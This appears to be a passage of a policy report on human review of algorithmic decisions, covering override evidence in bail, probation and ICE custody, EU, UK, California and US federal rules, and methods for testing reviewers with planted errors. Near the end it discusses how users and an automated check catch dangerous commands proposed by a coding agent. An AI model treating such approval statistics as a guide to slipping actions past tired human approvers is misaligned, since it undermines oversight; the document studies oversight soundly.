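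Suppose she finds another person's criminal record in a file, as there was in Martin's. If 20 of the 100 files with wrong recommendations contain this error, and 9 of the 900 with right ones do, then 20 of those 29 recommendations are wrong (69%), and she should usually override them. A telephone number might be missing from 25 of the files with wrong recommendations and 180 of the files with right ones. Only 12% of those 205 recommendations are wrong, so overriding them all would correct 25 mistakes and create 180.

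*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives data errors and unusual facts about a case as reasons to let a person override an algorithm. Allegheny's workers had strong clues to data errors because they could see facts that the tool had lost. But the study of these workers mainly compared their decisions with the output the tool would have produced if it had worked properly. It shows that people can help correct a faulty tool's errors, which is easier than improving on a working tool.

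Federal probation officers often made discretionary overrides without new information. More than half of the reasons they gave concerned things the PCRA already measured, such as substance abuse and criminal history. Raising someone's level for these reasons counts the same fact twice. The re-arrest figures don't support the view that the tool gave such facts too little weight, though the officers may have thought so. Some of their other reasons, such as having to monitor a person's location, were more about workload than risk.

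The sex-offence overrides were not selective either. In the 2016 study, officers changed the level of 77% of people convicted of a sex offence. Judiciary policy recommended putting them at the top level while an officer assessed them more thoroughly, so many of these overrides followed a general rule rather than an officer's judgment of the individual. By 2020, the policy had changed to require officers to finish a background investigation before assigning a level.

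The bail judges all received extra information, but most used it badly. The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, so a manager could not have used override rates to decide which judges to trust. Angelova and colleagues also cite research on hiring in which managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees.

### Testing whether a supervisor was right

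A supervisor who overrules an officer should face the same test. At ICE, the officer had interviewed the person, so the supervisor knew less than she did unless he learned something more. He could still improve her decisions if he had seen many more cases and knew how they had ended, or if he noticed that she had misread the record.

The missing-outcome problem also makes it hard to show that a supervisor was right to overrule an official. If the supervisor reverses a release, the person stays in detention and nobody learns what would have happened after release. Quasi-random assignment can help here too, if chance decides which supervisor reviews each case.

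Suppose three supervisors each review 100 releases that officers have ordered. The first lets them all stand, and 10 people get into trouble. The second reverses 50, and 5 of the remaining 50 people get into trouble. He has prevented about 5 bad releases, as many as he would expect to prevent by reversing half at random. The third also reverses 50, but only 1 of the remaining 50 people gets into trouble. She has prevented about 9 bad releases and caused about 41 needless detentions. She is clearly better than the second supervisor at identifying who would get into trouble, but her reversals did more good than harm only if a bad release is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a needless detention.

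To make this comparison, an agency has to record the officer's decision before the supervisor changes it. It also needs to record which supervisor reviewed the case, how the case reached that supervisor, the final decision, and what the person did after any release. It should also keep the supervisor's reasons, which can show whether the supervisor had new information or simply disagreed.

None of the studies of bail, probation or child welfare has all of these data, though the bail study comes close in one respect. Pretrial officers could recommend that the judge override the tool if a supervisor approved, and they did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Judges released some of these people anyway, so a researcher could estimate how risky the group was. But that would test only the requests supervisors approved, not the ones they turned down.

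This would be easier to do in federal probation. People stay in the community whether or not a supervisor approves an override, so researchers could compare re-arrests after approved and refused requests. They would need to adjust for the closer supervision that follows approval. The published figures cover only overrides that took effect. They suggest that supervisors approved many that did not improve prediction, but supervisors may also have refused worse ones.

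Hausman's research on ICE counts supervisors' reversals separately, but it can't show whether the people they kept in detention would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

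## What the law requires of a human reviewer

A law that lets an officer override a tool may achieve little if her supervisor can reverse the override. Most of the main rules seem to be designed for decisions with a single reviewer.

An invented case can test each of them. An officer receives 500 recommendations to detain in a year. She is trained, reads every file, and may override any recommendation. She orders 40 releases and her supervisor reverses 32 of them, so 492 people stay in detention as the tool recommended. The supervisor is human too, so the legal answer may depend on whether he reads each file and disagrees with her, or reverses her without opening the files because headquarters wants fewer releases.

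### Article 22, Uber and SCHUFA

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by law. Read literally, the right does not apply if a human takes any part in the decision. To narrow this gap, European data protection regulators issued guidance (quoted by Green) that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

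The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that their review was much more than symbolic. A company in this position therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did. A supervisor who reverses releases without opening the files would have little such evidence. But Uber's employees had gone along with the software, so the court did not have to decide what follows when an employee disagrees with it and her manager overrules her.

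In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, and a person who was refused a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, an applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the scoring company would not have counted as making a decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

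Under SCHUFA, the outcome matters as well as whether a human was present. An agency could hardly rely on the officer's 40 overrides if only 8 survived. Still, 492 matching outcomes don't prove that anyone drew strongly on the recommendation. The officer might have detained most of those people anyway, and if the supervisor reads the files, the agency can reply that he relied on them and not on the tool. The Court set no percentage and no method for distinguishing reliance from independent agreement. The case also involved two separate companies, so another court would have to extend the reasoning to an agency that runs its own tool.

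### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing, migration, welfare and hiring. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

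Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (a custody tool would normally be one) and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and both articles are in those sections.

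From December 2027, the officer's best argument would be that being reversed 32 times out of 40 shows she has neither the "authority" nor the "support" that Article 26 requires. The agency could answer that the article requires only authority over the tool's output, which she has, and that managers in every organisation correct their staff. The wording doesn't settle this, and neither article requires anyone to count reversals.

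Awareness of automation bias wouldn't much help a reviewer who stops overriding the tool because she expects to lose. She could already have a perfectly accurate view of its faults.

One rule in the Act makes an override harder to undo. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, the organisation may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If one of two reviewers refuses, the organisation cannot act unless a third person confirms the match. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate.

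### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

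The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, offers criteria in its draft guidance of 31 March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this has an "actual impact on the outcome"
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
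- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant data and factors into account

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part. The guidance was still a consultation draft in June 2026. The ICO intends to use it for a statutory code of practice, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

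The draft's criterion of "actual impact on the outcome" comes closer than anything in the AI Act to covering what happens to an override. In the 32 reversed cases the officer's review had no impact, so the agency would have to rely on the supervisor's review. He probably meets the criteria if he read the files; otherwise, arguably nobody does. But the draft doesn't discuss a second reviewer who reverses the first. It is also unclear about the 460 people whom the officer agreed to detain. She read their files and her decision stood, but she may have agreed in some cases because she expected the supervisor to reverse an override.

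The ICO once addressed that problem more directly. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes its advice that reviewers must be confident "they will not be penalised" for overriding a recommendation. The list in the 2026 draft does not include this, though the ICO says the list is not exhaustive. An agency could also argue that overruling a reviewer is not a penalty.

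In most cases, a decision that fails the UK test is still lawful, but the organisation must tell people about it and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this *intervention*, a review that people can ask for after an automated decision, from *involvement* before the decision. The safeguards therefore cover a person whose case got no human review, but not one whose case got a barely adequate review. In *Meaningful human involvement*, on recruitment, the ICO says that employers may choose either meaningful involvement before the decision or an automated decision with these safeguards. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

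The Secretary of State may, with Parliament's approval, declare that a particular kind of case does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to decide whether review counts as meaningful when managers routinely reverse the reviewers.

The amended *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) provisions set a parallel test for police and other law enforcement bodies, in force from the same date. These bodies may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security if they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The intelligence services have a much weaker test, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The officer in the example has that opportunity, so her decisions would not count as entirely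 automated even if her supervisor reversed all 40 of her releases.

### California

California's rules cover businesses, not public agencies, so this example uses a recruiter instead of an officer. Suppose she is allowed to recommend candidates the software rejected, but her manager usually removes them.

The state's privacy regulator adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025). Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, says the law firm Akin. The rules apply to software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As another firm, Kegler Brown, sets out, involvement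 requires a reviewer who:

- knows how to interpret and use the output
- analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If the manager rejects the recruiter's candidates without reading their applications, it's hard to find one person who meets all three conditions, because the recruiter did the analysis and the manager had the authority. A manager who did his own analysis would satisfy the definition. The definition doesn't cover how often he reverses her, but because it links authority to analysis, she at least has an argument against reversals made without analysis.

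An earlier version of the rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered software whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision. It would probably have covered the recruiter's tool no matter who made the final decision. The agency also removed a passage about evaluating the need for human involvement from the rules on risk assessments, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025).

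The final definition gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer. In *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, the law firm Littler suggests that employers may want to change their practices so that the rules don't apply, for example by adding adequate human review. The added review could be real, or it could only look adequate on paper.

### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that risk assessments for immigration detention, bail and pretrial release are high-impact. An official who thinks a particular use is not high-impact must explain why in writing.

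Having a human in the loop doesn't by itself exempt a tool from the OMB memorandum's rules, as it can in California. But the duty of oversight is vague. Agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", train the people who operate the system, and offer a timely human review or appeal where appropriate. The memorandum does not mention how supervisors respond when officials override a recommendation. An agency could count overrides as part of the monitoring that OMB requires, but it could comply without doing so.

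Agencies had a year to document these practices and must stop using AI that doesn't comply, unless an official grants a waiver. The guidance may not cover ICE's tool, which recommends detention for most of the people it assesses, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". The tool adds up points under weights chosen by officials, so it could fit that exclusion, although OMB also says that no system is too simple to count as AI.

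### Green's argument

Green thinks that better definitions of oversight would not solve the main problem. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and 7 require "meaningful" human input. His argument against all of them has six steps:

1. Governments want to use tools that make mistakes, carry biases or ignore facts that matter in individual cases.
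2. The policies allow this on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
3. The condition protects people only if that person can recognise bad recommendations and correct them.
4. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
5. The condition therefore leaves the tools' faults largely in place.
6. It still reassures legislators and the public, and it moves the blame from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

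He concludes that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty tools.

For the fourth step, Green cites studies in which training reduced automation bias but didn't remove it, and others in which explanations made people trust a tool more even when it was wrong. London police officers who checked a facial recognition system's matches believed them three times as often as the matches were correct.

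The evidence for the last step is mostly examples. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, its use needs a better justification than the judge's discretion. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although his department had chosen to use a system that he said was wrong 96% of the time.

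### Replies to Green

The fourth step is too general. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's call workers corrected many wrong scores, and a minority of bail judges did better than their tool. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. He thinks it might help, for instance, to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the tool's recommendation. But he doubts that design can fix everything, because agencies adopt a tool when it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

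That sounds more paradoxical than it is, since a reviewer who predicts worse overall can still know a fact that the tool lacks.

A defender of these laws could also reject the third step. People may reasonably want a human at a court or welfare office to hear them and answer for the decision, even if the human makes as many mistakes as the software. But this argument gives little support to a reviewer who only signs, or to a supervisor who cancels someone's release without reading the file.

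The sixth step is plausible but harder to prove. Showing that human oversight made a faulty tool acceptable would require knowing whether the agency would have dropped the tool without that oversight. ICE's statement that its officers always make the final custody decision is the kind of reassurance Green means, but ICE might well have kept the tool even if nobody had asked for reassurance.

### Evidence before deployment

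Green would require an agency to justify the tool in two stages before using it. He doesn't want the tool to decide alone.

First, the agency would write a report on whether the tool should be used in the decision. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
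|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only humans, with the tool used as far as research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only humans, with the tool used as far as research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to combine human judgment with an algorithm would have to show that people can oversee the algorithm and that their decisions improve when they use it. Until the agency showed this, the oversight would be presumed ineffective. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the algorithm, and monitoring its use after launch.

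In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. Federal agencies could publish their plans and respond to comments, as they do for regulations.

OMB's memorandum already requires part of the first stage. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it and have someone who did not develop it review the impact assessment. But OMB doesn't require evidence that officials catch the AI's mistakes, and no outside body has to approve the result.

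Green's experiments could miss the problem in the example. The officer might correct the tool's mistakes very well in a laboratory because no supervisor can reverse her there. Green does include supervisor approval of overrides among the practices researchers should evaluate, so a test could add a supervisor, but it would be harder to reproduce one who knows what headquarters wants.

An elected body might knowingly approve a harsh tool, so public approval can't guarantee a fair one, but it would make the choice visible. If ICE had needed approval for each major change to its tool, it would have had to defend ending release recommendations before it did so in June 2017.

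## Setting up and testing a human check

Someone certifying a human check can use a checklist or test what reviewers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two methods. A checklist might ask whether the reviewer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. It takes little work, but an office could tick every box and still miss most of the tool's mistakes. A test measures what reviewers catch, but it needs people who know how to run experiments, and a result from one office may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear answer. With either method, the agency first has to decide what the reviewer is supposed to catch.

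### Which errors the person should catch

*Errors* could mean several things in a custody office like Martin's. The record may contain someone else's missed court date. The clerk may have misapplied a rule. The tool may have no field for an important fact, such as a sick child at home, or it may predict badly.

An officer can find the first three kinds of error in a file or with a phone call, and a tester can plant them. Bad predictions are much harder to find one at a time. If a tool estimates that a man has a 20% risk of missing court and he misses it, the estimate may still have been right. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than their tool when they overrode it, so an agency could reasonably ask officers to look for the first three kinds of error and check the tool's predictions separately, over thousands of cases. But this might discourage the minority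 of officers who predict better than the tool.

The agency also has to decide which errors the check should catch. In its guidance on recruitment, the ICO describes a process in which a hiring manager reviews the scores and responses of successful candidates but rejects low scorers with a click. That manager can catch a weak candidate the software rated too highly, but not a strong one it rated too low.

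### Information the tool lacks

An officer who sees only the tool's inputs and its score can check little beyond the arithmetic. The agency can also give her the original records, an interview with the person being scored, or an explanation of the score.

The best field evidence for letting people check the original records comes from Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues think call workers there noticed wrong scores partly because they could still open the county's database, but the researchers couldn't test this because every worker had access. Reading the records also takes time, since a case can involve hundreds of pieces of data, which is why the county introduced the tool.

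Explanations take less work to produce because the software writes them, but the evidence for them is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. For example, an officer can check "missed court on 3 March and 9 June" by looking up two entries, but she has no way to check "unstable lifestyle". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

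Allegheny's tool showed a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers they didn't need to open the original records. A sensible compromise is to show the few facts that raised the score most, each with a link to its source.

### Training on known errors

Training can show officers past cases that the tool got wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, and lists accurate expectations of its performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. This suggests showing new officers some of these cases before they get used to a long run of good advice.

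General experience isn't enough to make someone a reliable check on wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

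Officers who see only failures in training could become reluctant to use an accurate tool, as participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments did after seeing errors. Training examples should therefore include correct recommendations in roughly the proportion officers will see at work. The examples also need regular updates, because they can only include errors that somebody has already found.

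### Deciding before the recommendation appears

The software can hide its recommendation until the officer has entered a provisional decision, or ask her to write down why the recommendation might be wrong. Researchers call these measures *cognitive forcing functions*.

Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these prompts with 199 people. The prompts reduced overreliance compared with plain explanations, but on average they were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

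*AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, which is the closest evidence to a custody decision. Three forcing prompts failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. An agency should test a prompt on its own staff before assuming it will reduce this bias.

Recording an officer's decision before showing the recommendation is still useful, because the agency can then see where the recommendation probably changed the decision, which an ordinary log doesn't show. Suppose officers' first decisions differ from the recommendation in 200 cases, and they switch to the recommendation in 120 of them. Somebody can read those 120 cases to see how many of the changes were improvements. However, an officer who knows that the recommendation is coming may enter a hasty guess or try to predict it. The method also takes longer, so a busy office could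 use it in a random tenth of its cases.

### Time per case

Experiments disagree about whether time pressure makes people follow a tool more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, suggests that the effect depends on the task. But an officer who has no time to open a file can't find errors in it, such as another man's court date. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit guidance, tells organisations to give reviewers "a manageable caseload" but doesn't suggest a number.

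An agency can work out how many cases an officer can properly decide in a day by timing officers who work without the tool. If a careful decision takes 12 minutes and an officer has six hours a day for files, she can decide 30. If the office gives her 75, she has less than five minutes for each. The agency could hire more officers, or ask her to read 30 files properly and let the other 45 go through unread. The second option would at least show which cases had a check, but it may be unlawful where the law requires human involvement in every decision.

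Human checks can also get weaker over a long session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and can ask permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful to begin with.

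Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length, and the testers stopped only six that it let through. Anthropic was promoting this check and doesn't report how many safe commands the check or the testers blocked in the experiment. Still, some errors don't need a person's attention. A custody office could have software compare birth dates to find mixed-up records, and save officers' time for other errors.

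### What needs written reasons

An agency can ask officers for reasons only when they override the tool, for every decision, or in a random sample of cases. The ICO expects organisations to log at least the reasons for overrides, but if officers have to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the tool is easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Labelling data is very different from deciding whether to detain someone, so the size of the effect may differ for officers, but asking for reasons when they agree too is easy to try.

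Officers override less readily when overriding takes extra paperwork, and requiring the same paperwork for every decision removes that difference. But if an officer has to write for two minutes in each of 30 cases a day, she loses an hour, and she may start pasting in the same paragraph, as visa officers at Croydon did. The agency could instead ask for reasons in one case in ten, whichever way she decided, and tell her which cases only after she has entered her decisions. A useful form would ask which document she checked and what it showed, since she could truthfully write "I agree with the assessment" whenever she follows the tool.

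### What supervisors review

Supervisors who check every override and a random sample of other decisions can find both mistaken overrides and cases where officers were wrong to follow the tool, but they may defer to the tool themselves. To guard against this, an agency can hide the recommendation and the officer's decision in the sampled files, ask the supervisor to decide the case, and then compare the supervisor's decision with both. This takes as long as the original decision, so the sample will have to be small.

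Supervisors should also give reasons when they reverse an officer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements from earlier research for an effective overseer. The first is "causal power", the ability to change what happens. An officer whose supervisor reverses most of her overrides has very little of it, however well she reads the files. In its audit guidance, the ICO says that reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior managers. It also recommends a way to reopen decisions in case of "one rogue human reviewer". That process should cover supervisors too.

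### A log of every change

For each case, the agency should save the tool's version, the inputs, the score, the recommendation, the officer's decision and the supervisor's. For each change to the tool, it should record the date, the old and new rules, the reason, and who approved it.

The inputs matter because an agency that recalculates an old score from today's records may get a number that nobody saw at the time. In Allegheny County, staff discovered the scoring fault only some time after the tool went into use. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't reproduce the fault and apply it to calls from before the tool was introduced. Some inputs had also changed for ordinary reasons, for instance because investigators had come to think a different adult was responsible.

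Before changing the tool, the agency can run the new version on last year's cases and count how many recommendations differ. If 90 people would move from "release" to "detain", someone should read those files before the change takes effect. The agency should also avoid changing the scores, the recommendations and the review rule on the same day, or their effects will be as hard to separate as they were at ICE.

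### Planting 40 errors

The agency can test the whole arrangement by placing cases with known wrong recommendations among ordinary ones and seeing how many end in the right decision. The ICO's audit guidance lists a similar option, "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information.

Suppose the custody office uses 40 such cases over a month in which officers handle about 1,000. A panel chooses the cases and agrees on the right decision for each before the test. The errors must be ones an officer could find, such as a record belonging to someone else. The wrong recommendations should include both "detain" and "release". A closed case isn't suitable just because a released man later missed court, since releasing him may have been reasonable given what anyone knew at the time.

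Nobody should spend a night in a cell because of a test. The office therefore needs several safeguards:

- The files are invented, or altered copies of closed cases with the names changed.
- The software blocks any decision in a test case before it reaches the jail or the court.
- One person outside the chain of command has the list of test cases and can stop the test.
- Ordinary cases don't wait longer because of the extra files.
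- The office keeps the results out of officers' personnel records and out of the data it uses to adjust the tool.

Anthropic's experiment used a simple version of this, since it changed only the text that testers saw and the dangerous command never ran. Invented files can be realistic enough for some purposes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, tested trainee radiologists on synthetic cases with detailed patient histories. But an officer may telephone the employer named in an invented file, so someone has to answer that number.

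Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not when or on which files. Too many planted errors would reveal the test or make officers unusually suspicious. The mammogram experiment used 12 wrong suggestions in 40, which would be far too many for an office whose tool is usually right.

The test should also use the people who will do the job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid online participants with little reason to check anything. Testing with such participants could therefore overstate automation bias among officers.

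### The figure to report

Officers catch 12 of the 40 errors and override those recommendations. Their supervisors let 6 of the overrides stand, reverse the other 6, and correct none of the 28 errors that the officers missed.

| Measure | Result | Range compatible with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the officers caught | 12 of 40 (30%) | 17% to 47% |
| Correct overrides the supervisors let stand | 6 of 12 (50%) | 21% to 79% |
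| Errors corrected in the final decision | 6 of 40 (15%) | 6% to 30% |

The agency should report the 15%, because the final decision is the one that affects the person in the file. If these had been real cases, 34 of the 40 people would have received the wrong decision. The 30% measures how well officers read files, and reporting it instead would count six people as helped who weren't. The other two rows show what to fix. Here, more training for officers might achieve little while supervisors undo half of their correct overrides.

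With only 40 cases, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. That is precise enough to show that this office clearly failed if the agency had decided beforehand that the check must correct at least half of the errors. But if the office retrains everyone and then corrects 12 of 40, the improvement could easily be luck. With 400 planted errors and the same 15% corrected, the range would narrow to about 12% to 19%.

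The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one officer's results tend to resemble each other. If each of *n* officers handles *m* planted cases, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same officer, then

effective number of cases = n × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

With eight officers, five cases each and ρ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 40 ÷ 1.8, or about 22. Adding officers therefore helps more than giving the same officers more cases. The same applies to supervisors, but an office may have only two.

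The 15% also has to be reported alongside the harm the check does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says that effective oversight should reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI. Suppose the panel also picks 200 ordinary cases in which it thinks the tool is right, and 5 of them (2.5%) end in an override that stands. If the tool is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 real cases, the check would correct 15 of those errors but overturn about 22 of the 900 correct recommendations, so the office would make slightly fewer errors by following the tool every time.

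Having other officers decide the same 40 cases without seeing a recommendation can also show whether the tool misled anyone. If they get 25 right and 15 wrong, the tool's advice and the supervisors' reversals together account for 19 of the 34 wrong decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. By that standard, 19 extra errors would be a lot. An office that plants wrong recommendations without making this comparison can't know whether it has extra errors like these.

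Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. It would make sense to repeat them after any large change to the tool, the review rule or the staff. Langer and colleagues also point out that almost any arrangement can look like the best one possible after the fact. An agency can avoid this problem by writing down its pass mark before testing starts.

### Warning signs between tests

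Between tests, organisations can use ordinary records to decide where to look. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO advised organisations in 2019 to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because an officer with an accurate tool should agree with it most of the time. Both signs can have innocent explanations.

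| Warning sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides of one kind of recommendation | Officers are afraid to override it, or share its leaning | That recommendation is nearly always right | Plant errors of that kind |
| Decisions within seconds | Officers aren't reading the files | They read the file before opening the tool, or the case is simple | Time the whole case, and compare planted errors with easy cases |
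| Overrides fall just after an edit to the tool | The agency has fitted the tool to its staff's habits | The edit fixed a real fault | Run old cases through both versions and compare the results with outcomes |
| Supervisors reverse only overrides | They are protecting the tool or following a policy | They see only overrides, or the other decisions are sound | Have someone else read a random sample of both |

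None of the checks involves asking officers to override more often. An office with a quota for overrides would soon meet it, probably by changing decisions that hardly matter.

The same difficulty arises with AI agents, whose users may have to approve dozens of actions in a session. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. An earlier Anthropic study, as described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, or how many dangerous commands they stop. The rate also excludes actions the agent took without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions now start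 in a mode that skips the requests. Because these users were supervising their own software projects, the rate can't show how often an officer would approve an agent's decision about someone else, or what her supervisor would do if she refused.
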